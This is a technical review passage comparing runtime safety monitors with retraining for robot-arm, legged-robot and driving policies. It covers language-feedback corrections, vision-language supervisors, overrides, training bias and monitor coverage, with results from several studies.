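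Early alarms leave less data for correcting the policy, because each of the three recorded runs ends at the alarm or when the arm leaves the workspace. For the bowl task with the two largest rotations, the sensitive threshold left 94 and 85 steps of data, less than five seconds of movement each, and the corrected policy completed 1 of 20 runs. The constant threshold left 141 and 115 steps, and the corrected policy completed 16 of 20. An engineer might therefore use one threshold to protect the arm and another to collect data, although more of the recorded runs end in a violation when the alarm comes later.

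The monitor didn't have to be rebuilt, because the barrier was trained on a healthy arm and the correction makes the faulty arm behave more like a healthy one. With the correction, the number of runs with an alarm fell from 137 to 33. A larger change to the policy could make the old barrier invalid. In a smaller test system, Cao and colleagues retrained the policy and the barrier together. The share of runs that left the safe set was 42.9% without a stop, 22.7% with a stop and 0.04% after retraining.

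### What the operator learns

The alarm means that the barrier value has been rising in a way that would be unlikely if the certificate were valid, but it doesn't identify the cause. The certificate may have been wrong all along, the arm may be faulty or something may be pushing it, and each problem needs a different repair. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a robot may collide with something while a monitor is still diagnosing the problem, so it makes sense to stop the arm before looking for the cause.

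The correction could supply part of that missing explanation. If G shows that commands to the right now move the hand forward, the monitor could report a 90-degree rotation. A large change in c would suggest a constant push. Cao and colleagues use these values only to repair the commands, but an engineer could read them directly after the three extra runs.

A policy can reach for the wrong object even when the arm is healthy. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor for this mistake, which stops the robot when the policy's attention stays away from the object named in the instruction. In tests with four policies, it detected 87 to 100% of failures and stopped 3 to 5% of successful runs, but neither rate has a guaranteed limit. Most of the failures it missed were physical ones, where the policy attended to the right object but the hand failed to grasp it. An alarm gives the operator something to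 correct, perhaps by rewording the instruction.

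## What a sentence of feedback can fix in a robot policy

A person watching a robot arm can often describe its mistake in a sentence, such as "it should have reached lower". In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned such sentences into small changes to the motor commands of π0.5, the policy used on Cao and colleagues' robot arm, without changing the policy itself. Other researchers have used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, for a similar job.

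The policies in these studies learned mainly from demonstrations rather than trial and error. The methods for changing a command would also work with a reinforcement learning agent if its actions are amounts, such as a distance or a force. The cleaning robot couldn't follow "a little further" because it has no action halfway between cleaning and charging. The findings about which mistakes occur apply less well to reinforcement learning agents. A policy that copies successful demonstrations has little practice in recovering from errors, while an agent trained by trial and error has made many errors. That agent may instead fail because its reward favors a risky action, which a small adjustment to one movement wouldn't fix. The studies also count completed tasks, not safety violations, so their gains don't show that the robots became safer.

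### Four kinds of failure

LIBERO-90 is a set of 90 simulated tabletop tasks with 74 different instructions. Kwon and colleagues ran π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on it after both had trained on 40 other LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60. One annotator then assigned each failing instruction to one of four modes.

| Failure mode | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
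|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when the instruction names the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps a few centimeters too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

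The two policies have different designs but failed in nearly the same proportions. The similarity could equally come from their shared training tasks or from a general weakness of such policies.

Kwon and colleagues argue that their method can correct only execution misalignment, because the correction is brief and the policy then continues alone. If the hand is above the right bowl but slightly too high, a short downward push may be enough. But if the policy has picked the wrong bowl, it will probably steer back to it when the push ends. A push also can't add steps that are missing from the policy's plan. The argument is plausible, but they tested it only on two long robot tasks, and in simulation they wrote corrections only for execution misalignment.

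### From a sentence to a movement

A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence. GPT-5 mini, a language model, converts each clause into four items. For example, if the person wants the hand to go further down between one and two seconds into the run, the items are:

- dimension: height
- direction: downwards, written as −1
- size: "more"
- time window: from 1 to 2 seconds

The other possible dimensions are the two horizontal directions, three rotations and the gripper.

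GPT-5 mini then picks a number for the size. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. Kwon and colleagues set these ranges after a few trials in simulation. During the window, the arm receives

corrected command = policy's command + w · φ(t),

where w is the size with its sign, and φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Suppose w is −0.6 and the policy asks for an upward movement of 0.1. At the peak of the correction, the command is −0.5, so the hand moves down at half its maximum speed.

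Most corrections had one or two clauses, and none had more than five. In one task, the arm got stuck at a drawer. Pushing the arm down for the first half second was enough for the policy to finish.

### How many failures the sentences fixed

Kwon and colleagues tested corrections only on π0.5. In simulation, they repeated failed runs with the correction for the task. On a physical arm, they moved the robot's base, which made the policy miss most of its grasps, and then applied a correction in every trial.

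| Test | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Simulation, LIBERO-90 | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Physical arm, familiar object (each of two conditions) | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Physical arm, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Physical arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In simulation, corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed runs on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on LIBERO-90. All 33 LIBERO-90 recoveries came from four instructions, because Kwon and colleagues wrote no corrections for the other nine with execution misalignment. Corrections worked best when the policy failed the same way every time. They rescued 9 of 10 failed attempts to put a bowl in a drawer, but did worst on closing the drawer, where the failures varied.

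Repeating only the failed runs leaves out any successes that the correction would have spoiled. The net gain from using it in every run is

gain = p · r − (1 − p) · b,

where p is the share of runs that fail without the correction, r the share of those that it rescues and b the share of successful runs that it spoils. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave, Kwon and colleagues measured all three. The correction rescued 5 of 9 failures and spoiled 8 of 41 successes. As a second attempt after each failure, it raises the number of successes from 41 to 46 out of 50, but in every run it lowers the number to 38. The higher figure is relevant only if the robot can safely fail first and try again.

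Kwon and colleagues didn't test how many failed runs would have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, using an unchanged π0.5 on four other simulated tasks. On the task where correction helped, 43.2% of failed runs succeeded when repeated without correction and 63.5% succeeded with a learned correction, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues could have been luck. A scripted return to an earlier arm position, always at the same moment, produced a gain they couldn't distinguish from the learned system's.

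The results on the physical arm are unlikely to be luck, because the policy kept missing in the same way until it received a correction. But "one sentence" slightly understates the human effort. Each condition had three sets of ten trials, and the researchers themselves wrote a separate correction for each failing set. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write, and they could revise one that didn't work.

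They also gave GPT-5 mini the failure videos and asked it to write the same kind of correction. Its corrections rescued none of the simulated failures in up to 10 attempts. The model could turn a person's sentence into numbers, but apparently couldn't judge from a video how large the error was or when it happened. If repeated runs often succeeded by luck, some of these attempts should have worked too, but the model's corrections may have spoiled them, since even "slightly" means at least 30% of the largest possible step.

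### Supervisors that correct movements

Other vision-language models have done better after training on failures. To create training examples, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, took successful simulated movements and, at one stage, shifted the hand, rotated it or froze the arm. If the task then failed, a program calculated a movement from the faulty path back to the correct one. It kept the example only if the task succeeded when replayed with that movement. This gave about 131,000 failures with known corrections, and the researchers added about 56,000 examples without failures.

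Every 10 steps, the trained model identifies the robot's current subtask and checks whether something is going wrong. If so, it outputs the type of error, such as a shift along one axis, and seven numbers that the arm executes as a corrective movement. The policy then resumes control. The explanation is only a short label, but nobody has to translate it into a movement.

Lin and colleagues tested three policies on picking up, pushing and stacking cubes, with 75 runs per policy. The average success rate rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST. The gain for π0-FAST is only three more successful runs, so it could be due to chance.

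In *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor gives corrections in words, much as Kwon and colleagues' human observer does. Whenever the policy is about to open or close the gripper, the supervisor receives a camera image and a question about whether to go ahead. It answers "yes", or "no" followed by directions such as "Move up. Large. Move left. Small." A program converts "small" and "large" into fixed step sizes and adds them to the command. The supervisor doesn't have to judge when to act, because an upcoming gripper movement triggers it. Its answers don't include a reason for the predicted failure.

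Across two simulated and two physical tasks, the supervisor raised average success from 74.4% to 82.1%, and the number of successful runs from 112 to 124 of 148. A version without the directions reached only 75.4%, so the directions provided most of the gain. When the researchers randomly disturbed the hand's movements, success was 50.8% without the supervisor and 66.1% with it. Compared with the undisturbed scores, that is a drop of 23.6 percentage points without the supervisor and 16 with it. Yang and colleagues report the first drop as 31.3 points because they measured it from the undisturbed score with the supervisor.

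### Explanations that go back to a planner

A corrective movement doesn't help if the robot has the wrong plan. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to monitor a robot system in which a language model writes a list of subtasks and a separate policy carries out each one. The monitor checks the plan for errors such as a missing step or the wrong object, and compares images from before and after each subtask. If it finds a failure, it sends its written reasoning to the planner as a hint for a new plan, or the robot repeats the subtask. The robot can retry up to three times.

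In simulation, Guardian raised the average success rate from 45% to 54%. The table totals the results of three tasks on a physical arm. In the disturbed runs, a person moved objects or swapped one for another.

| Model checking the robot | Normal runs | Disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Not trained on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained on failures, no written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
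| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained model helped when something had gone wrong but made normal runs worse, because it was poor at distinguishing success from failure. Most of Guardian's gain remained without written reasoning, so detecting a failure and retrying mattered more than the explanation. The reasoning added eight successes in 120 runs, some of which may have come from better detection, since Guardian is slightly more accurate when it writes out its reasoning.

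Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained AHA, an earlier model that only describes failures, such as the gripper turning to the wrong angle. Other programs used its descriptions to revise plans, check subtasks or rewrite the reward function for a reinforcement learning agent. Success rates were on average 21.4 percentage points higher with AHA's descriptions than with those from GPT-4 models. This comparison doesn't show how much the robots gained from having feedback at all.

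### Why the results conflict

Differences between the tasks explain part of the conflict. Guardian and AHA can help with planning errors because their explanations go to a program that accepts text, whereas Kwon and colleagues' method can only push the arm. But the misplaced, rotated and stuck hands in FailSafe are much the same errors as execution misalignment, and its model produced useful corrections for them.

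Training on failures is a better explanation. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which had not been trained on their failures, on 1,712 examples. It judged correctly whether a failure had occurred in 70% of the examples, compared with 91% for their own model. The gap was much larger for the corrective movements. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as the correct movement and 0 means no relation to it, the trained model scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.01, even though GPT-4o had received detailed instructions, an example and the range of possible movements. GPT-5 mini's failure in Kwon and colleagues' study fits this pattern.

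A more capable general model might not solve the problem. Kwon and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy, in which the model often seemed to understand the task but misjudged lift height, approach angle or timing. Training on failures has limits too. FailSafe's main tests used its three training tasks, although with new starting positions, and it also helped with some unfamiliar objects. None of these studies tested a trained supervisor on Kwon and colleagues' arm after its base had moved, a test that would compare the supervisor more directly with a person.

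How the studies count success affects the size of the gains but can't explain why GPT-5 mini rescued no failed runs. Kwon and colleagues would have counted any failed run it rescued, and they did not subtract successes it might have turned into failures. FailSafe and FPC-VLA supervised every run, so their results include any harm from unnecessary corrections.

### When the answer comes too late

Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per check with written reasoning and 0.68 seconds without it. Cao and colleagues' robot arm receives 20 commands per second, so it would receive 86 commands during the slower check and about 14 during the faster one. With the most severe faults, the arm could leave its workspace in less than half the time the slower check takes. Guardian works despite this delay because it checks plans and finished subtasks, when the arm can stand still. Both versions are too slow for a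 pole that falls past its limit within a tenth of a second.

Calling the supervisor less often reduces the total delay. FPC-VLA takes 1.77 seconds to make a decision with the supervisor and 0.18 seconds without it, but it calls the supervisor at most three times per task. Opening a drawer and placing an apple inside took 40.5 seconds with the supervisor, compared with 35.2 seconds without it. However, the robot is unsupervised between calls, so the supervisor can't respond if an object slips after the grasp.

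A large model can also run in the background while a smaller network controls the robot. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the large part of a policy takes about 319 milliseconds and the small part about 5. A supervisor could work the same way, but the situation would have changed by the time its advice arrived. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four ways to handle outdated observations in robot policies. On a set of simulated control tasks, the most effective method adds a small correction to every command, and the policy still solved over 90% of the tasks with a delay of eight steps. On Cao and colleagues' arm, eight steps would last 0.4 seconds, less time than Guardian's faster check takes.

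*VLA-Corrector* (2026) gets the substitute action from the original policy, π0.5. If a separate verifier detects a risk, the system discards π0.5's planned commands and queries it again with a recovery instruction. This avoids waiting for a large supervisor to work out a movement, but π0.5 has to interpret the new instruction correctly. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, misunderstood instructions were π0.5's most common problem.

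Kwon and colleagues' method adds almost no delay during a run, because the person has already written the correction and the robot only adds it to the command. But someone must first see the policy fail, which may be acceptable when the arm misses a cup. If a failure could injure someone, the robot would also need a fast alarm and a protective stop like those of Cao and colleagues.

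## Monitoring compared with retraining the policy

The table below compares the eight cases. Its fourth column uses the three questions from the first section: why the action is dangerous, why the policy chose it, and why the substitute is better.

| Case | What the monitor must know | When it acts | Question it answers | Source of the substitute | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Spieker, cleaning robot | Exact environment model | Before use | Why the action is dangerous | Language model | Exact under the model, for total risk |
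| Gross, platelet orders | Exact environment model | Before use | Whether the substitute is better, and partly why the policy chose its action | Engineer | Exact under the model, for total risk |
| Rieder and colleagues, shield with decision trees | Exact model of everything that affects safety | Before each action | Why the action is dangerous | List of permitted actions | Exact under the model, for each step |
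| Goodall and Belardinelli, Gaussian process shield | Equations for the backup, data on the system's movements | Before each action | None | Backup policy | Statistical, for the whole run |
| Shefin and colleagues, xSRL | Recorded runs that include collisions | Before each action | Partly why the action is dangerous | Learned safety policy | Measured only |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues, SMARLA | The policy's reward estimates, labeled runs | After each step | None directly | None | Measured only |
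| Cao and colleagues, robot arm | Full simulator state, runs of a healthy arm | After each step | None | Protective stop | Statistical, for false alarms only |
| Kwon and colleagues, one-sentence corrections | A failed run and a person who watched it | At a preset time in later runs | None, since the person supplies the explanation | The person's sentence | Measured only |

The exact guarantees all depend on an environment model, and they cover different things. Storm computes the total risk, which can still be high. A shield limits only the risk of each step, and Cao and colleagues' monitor has no limit on missed violations.

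Only the platelet study examines in any depth why the policy chose an action. An override works whatever the reason was, but retraining depends on knowing it. If the reward favors the dangerous action, more training on the same reward will strengthen the mistake.

### Ways to retrain

The simplest retraining method adds a cost for each violation and lets the policy keep learning. A fixed penalty worked well in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, but results vary. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three simulated legged robots with a limit of 0.05 falls per run. Both algorithms met the limit on HalfCheetah, the easiest robot to keep upright. On Go1, a four-legged robot, CPO settled at 0.96 falls per run, about 19 times the limit, and fell more often than a policy trained with no safety cost. These policies learned from scratch, so a policy that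 already walks well might respond better to an added cost.

Another method restarts training from the most critical states. StateMask, which Cheng and others introduced in 2023, finds these states with a second network. At each step, this mask network either keeps the policy's action or replaces it with a random one, and it learns to do so without changing the total reward. A state is critical if the mask network rarely randomizes the action there. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) describes a later version that finds states critical to a whole group of agents acting together.

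Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *RICE* that further training that starts only from critical states can make an agent worse. In a driving task, the trained agent had an average reward of 10.30. Further training from critical states alone overfitted the agent to a narrow set of situations and reduced its reward to 7.62, while ordinary further training raised it to 13.37. RICE therefore starts some runs from critical states and the rest from the usual starting points, and adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This raised the reward to 17.03. The same procedure with randomly chosen states reached only 11.72, so the choice of states mattered in this task. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, all the methods ended within 1% of each other.

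These gains are in reward, and the policy doesn't always make a dangerous mistake in a state that is critical for reward. RICE can even miss such a mistake. Suppose a policy in the treatment model begins with a1, and the reward is 1 for survival. The patient survives with probability 0.32, but choosing at random between a0 and a1 would raise this to 0.59. RICE's mask network is trained on the task reward plus a small bonus for each randomized action, so it would randomize the action in state 0 and mark the state as unimportant, although the policy's only mistake happens there. Cheng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that random actions are never better on average than the policy's own. StateMask's original formula penalizes a change in reward in either direction, so it would mark state 0 as important.

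Developers can also use the monitor while training or retraining the policy. In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli keep the shield active during and after training. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the monitor to retrain a policy that has already finished training. The policy runs together with a safety controller, then learns to imitate the actions in the resulting safe runs, including the controller's substitutes. This repeats until the controller no longer intervenes or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds.

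### One driving policy, overridden and retrained

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) compared overriding a neural driving policy with retraining it. They used 1,708 simulated scenarios based on nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of these scenarios.

Their override leaves the policy's network unchanged and adds a learned correction to its planned path:

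new action = original action + g · correction,

where g is 0 or 1. One network estimates whether the original policy will stay safe from the current state. Another estimates whether the correction can bring the car back to a state where the original policy is safe. The correction switches on when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It switches off when the first rises above 0.9.

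In one scenario, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. The original policy brakes and collides. The override speeds the car up slightly in three short periods totaling about two seconds, and the car passes safely. Removing the correction in either of the first two periods causes a collision. A monitor that always responded by braking could have made this situation worse.

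For comparison, Guan and Li retrained all of the policy's weights by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios they used to train the override.

| Result | Original policy | With override | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired | – | 117 of 244 | 111 of 244 |
| Safe scenarios that became unsafe | – | 13 of 1,464 | 593 of 1,464 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

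The two methods repaired almost the same number of scenarios, but retraining created so many new failures that the policy became about three times as likely to drive unsafely. The paper's abstract reports that the override reduced safety incidents by 48%, but that figure counts only the repairs. Including the 13 new failures the override caused, the reduction is 43%.

However, the comparison puts retraining at a disadvantage, because the retrained policy practiced only on dangerous scenarios, much like the agent that RICE's developers restarted only from critical states. Mixing in ordinary scenarios and penalizing large departures from the original policy would probably have saved many of the 593. Guan and Li were also testing an override they had developed themselves. In a smaller test system, Cao and colleagues found that retraining prevented far more violations than stopping did. The driving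 study is good evidence that careless retraining can do great damage, but weaker evidence that overriding is better than careful retraining.

### What each repair costs

A monitor uses computing time for as long as the policy is in service. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the monitor first simulates the policy for T steps. If that path is unsafe, it searches for a safe way to continue after the proposed action, and if it finds none, it searches for a substitute. The total time is then at least

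T · (time per policy decision) + time to check the action + time to find a substitute.

Suppose T is 20, a policy decision takes 1 millisecond and each search takes 30. An ordinary step takes 20 milliseconds, but an override takes 80, too long for a robot arm that needs a new command every 50. A retrained policy adds no delay, although training can be expensive. Cheng and colleagues give the example of AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft and took more than a month to train. Retraining an agent at that level can cost millions of dollars. Further training usually costs much less, but RICE needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. A learned override, such as Guan and Li's, also needs training data.

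Overrides are usually quicker to deploy than retrained policies, because a retrained policy needs a complete new audit. Zhou and colleagues stop retraining when the safety controller no longer intervenes in the sampled runs, but a controller that stays inactive in 300 runs could still be needed in about 1% of future runs.

Overriding a policy's actions and retraining the policy can both introduce new failures. An override can do so only in runs where it acts. Guan and Li's override acted in 5.81% of the originally safe scenarios, or about 85. If the simulation is repeatable, the 13 new failures must be among these, so about 15% of the safe scenarios with an intervention ended in a violation. Retraining can introduce failures in any run. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues generate safe training examples that are as close as possible to what the original policy would have done. They report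 that this works in simulated driving even when the safety controller has only an approximate model of the car.

Task performance can also rise or fall. Guan and Li's override changed the average driving scores in originally safe scenarios by less than half a point out of 100, but the Gaussian process shield lost most of the available reward when the cart had to move. Zhou and colleagues point out that frequent switching between two controllers can cause further losses. Retraining can improve task performance as well as repair mistakes, and RICE raised the reward in all eight of its main test tasks. Guan and Li's retrained policy became more efficient, but its scores for risk, comfort and compliance fell sharply.

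A patched policy still depends on its monitor for safety, so the original mistakes return if the monitor's sensor fails. When Haroon and colleagues fixed how long a pendulum policy had to hold each command, the monitor overrode 80.6% of the policy's decisions, making the backup the main controller. Retraining can produce a policy that is safe by itself, but only if the developer tests it with the monitor switched off.

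The choice between monitoring and retraining often depends on what the developer can access. Zhou and colleagues' method needs the policy's weights, though not its original training data. Most monitors need only the state and the proposed action. A developer without the weights could train a new network to copy the policy's behavior and then retrain the copy, as Cheng and colleagues did with a Hopper policy trained by a different algorithm. The copy may behave differently from the original in rare situations, so it would need its own audit.

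### How overrides distort learning

When a monitor is active during training, the reward may come from a different action than the one the policy proposed. Suppose the treatment policy proposes a1, the monitor executes a0, and 86% of patients survive. If the training program records this result under a1, it will rate a1 as highly as a0. Training then won't discourage the policy from proposing a1, and 68% of patients would die if the monitor failed.

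Recording the executed action instead is correct but creates another problem. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, assumes that the policy it is training chose the actions in the data. The usual remedy weights each action by

probability under the policy / probability under the controller that chose it.

For motor commands, these probabilities are densities over a continuous range. A recovery policy that always gives one exact command has no density, so the ratio is undefined.

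In SafeExplorer, the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright position, and returns control once the robot is back inside. Daneshmand and colleagues avoid the ratio by adjusting only the choices that the policy made itself:

update = average of [total reward · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], summed over the steps t inside the safe region.

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the network's weights that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The formula can leave out this term for the recovery steps because the recovery policy's behavior doesn't depend on the weights being updated. The total reward still covers the whole run, including during and after a rescue.

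This removes the bias in estimates of how well the policy and the recovery policy perform together. It doesn't by itself teach the policy to work without the recovery policy, because a policy that relies on recoveries that carry little penalty may score well under the same formula. SafeExplorer therefore gives no task reward during recovery. It also enlarges the safe region over time, so that the policy has to handle more situations, and trains the policy to imitate successful recovery actions.

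On HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1, PPO without a recovery policy had about 255, 43 and 21 times as many falls during training as SafeExplorer, which earned similar or higher reward. A version that treated recovery actions as the policy's own had 11, 5.2 and 3.4 times as many falls as SafeExplorer, but that gap reflects the whole method. Correcting the update alone gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. The improvement came when Daneshmand and colleagues combined the corrected update with the other changes.

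The fall counts also leave out the many falls during the recovery policy's own training. Including them reduces the advantage to about 21 times for HalfCheetah, 2 for Ant and 2.8 for Go1. A developer who reuses the same recovery policy for several training runs would incur these falls only once.

Tests with the recovery policy switched off show how much the trained policies still relied on it. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose recovery policy often failed, the SafeExplorer policy earned an average reward of 3,124 with 90 falls, while the PPO policy earned 299 with 939 falls. The Go1 policy earned less without the recovery policy, and still needed it in about 5% of steps at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping the recovery policy permanently.

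*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) also found that some of its 880 agents, trained in 88 setups, came to depend on the monitor. Penalizing the agent when the monitor intervened was one of the most effective ways to train a safe agent. Reward design generally mattered more than protecting the agent from unsafe states during training. The study left the comparison between correcting an agent during training and retraining it afterwards to future work.

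### When a safer driver makes the car less safe

Retraining a policy can also make an unchanged monitor less useful. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a driving policy at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and paired each version with the same monitor, an emergency braking system. The monitor measured distances with lidar, a laser sensor, and braked when the distance and relative speed of an object ahead required it. The policy used other sensors.

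The researchers created 2,400 test scenarios from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each version of the policy drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the drive with the monitor, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This let them check whether braking would have prevented that crash. It also meant the monitor couldn't cause any crashes, so the study probably overstates the monitor's benefit.

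With twice the usual number of vehicles, the rates for C2 and C5 correspond to these counts over 100 kilometers:

| Crashes per 100 km | C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 69 | 51 |
| Prevented by braking | 52 | 31 |
| Missed by the monitor | 17 | 20 |

Further training made the policy safer, removing 18 crashes. But the monitor prevented 21 fewer crashes than before and missed 3 more, so the car as a whole became less safe. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented, its coverage, fell from 75% to 60%. In general,

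crashes with the monitor = crashes without it · (1 − coverage).

This could happen if C5 had learned to brake for cars ahead, a situation the monitor handles well, but now sometimes steered into cars beside it. Terrosi and colleagues don't break the crashes down by type, so the actual difference between C2 and C5 is unknown.

Lower coverage is harmless if the number of missed crashes doesn't rise. If training had removed all 52 crashes that the monitor could prevent and left the other 17, coverage would be zero, but the car would be as safe without the monitor as it was before with it. The danger comes from assuming that coverage stays the same. An engineer who measured it with C2 and applied it to C5 would expect about 13 crashes per 100 kilometers here instead of 20.

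C5 with the monitor did worse than C2 with the monitor at all four traffic levels, although the difference was small at the easiest level. Both did better than C1 with the monitor. The policy still drove very poorly, and Terrosi and colleagues tested only one sequence of training stages. They present the result as proof that the problem can occur, without claiming that it is common. They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the problem worse. This seems plausible for a method like Zhou and colleagues', because the policy learns mainly from dangers that the monitor can already detect.

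### Choosing a repair and testing it fairly

A monitor is the better choice when the policy performs well overall and its failures are easy to recognize in time to prevent them. It may be the only choice if a supplier won't release the policy's weights. It is also useful as a temporary fix while a developer works on a new version of the policy.

Retraining is better when the monitor would have to intervene constantly, or when it can't finish its checks before the system must act. It is also better for mistakes that begin long before the danger is visible, such as the cleaning robot's failure to charge in time, unless the monitor can look that far ahead. To retrain the policy, the developer needs a reliable signal for violations and enough ordinary situations in the training data to preserve what the policy already does well.

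Using both monitoring and retraining is reasonable when a violation could injure someone and the developer can keep training the policy. The monitor protects the system during retraining, and its interventions show where the policy needs more training. The developer then needs to test each new version of the policy with the monitor. If the monitor estimates the original policy's future behavior, like those of Guan and Li or Shefin and colleagues, the developer also needs to update it.

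*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and defenses against them, argues that tests of runtime monitors should report the gain in safety, task success under normal conditions, delay, how often the monitor intervenes, and how often recovery succeeds, all together. Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. For example, a robot that never moves has no collisions, and a monitor that rarely intervenes may be missing most of the danger.

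Guan and Li's override acted in 82.79% of the originally unsafe scenarios, or about 202 of 244, and 117 of those (about 58%) ended safely. In the remaining 42 of the 244, it never switched on, either because it didn't detect the danger or because it classified recovery as impossible. The overall repair rate of 48% doesn't distinguish failed recoveries from scenarios where the override never acted, although the first need a better correction and the second possibly a better danger estimate.

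Liu and colleagues also recommend reporting false stops and whether the monitor is independent of the system it checks. A monitor that uses the same camera as the policy may miss the same obstacle. The slowest check matters as well as the average delay, since one late override can cause a crash.

A comparison with retraining should apply these measures to the original and retrained policies, each with and without the monitor. All four combinations should face the same scenarios, including many that the original policy already handled safely. In Terrosi and colleagues' heavier traffic, C5 had fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor (51 against 69) but more with it (20 against 17).
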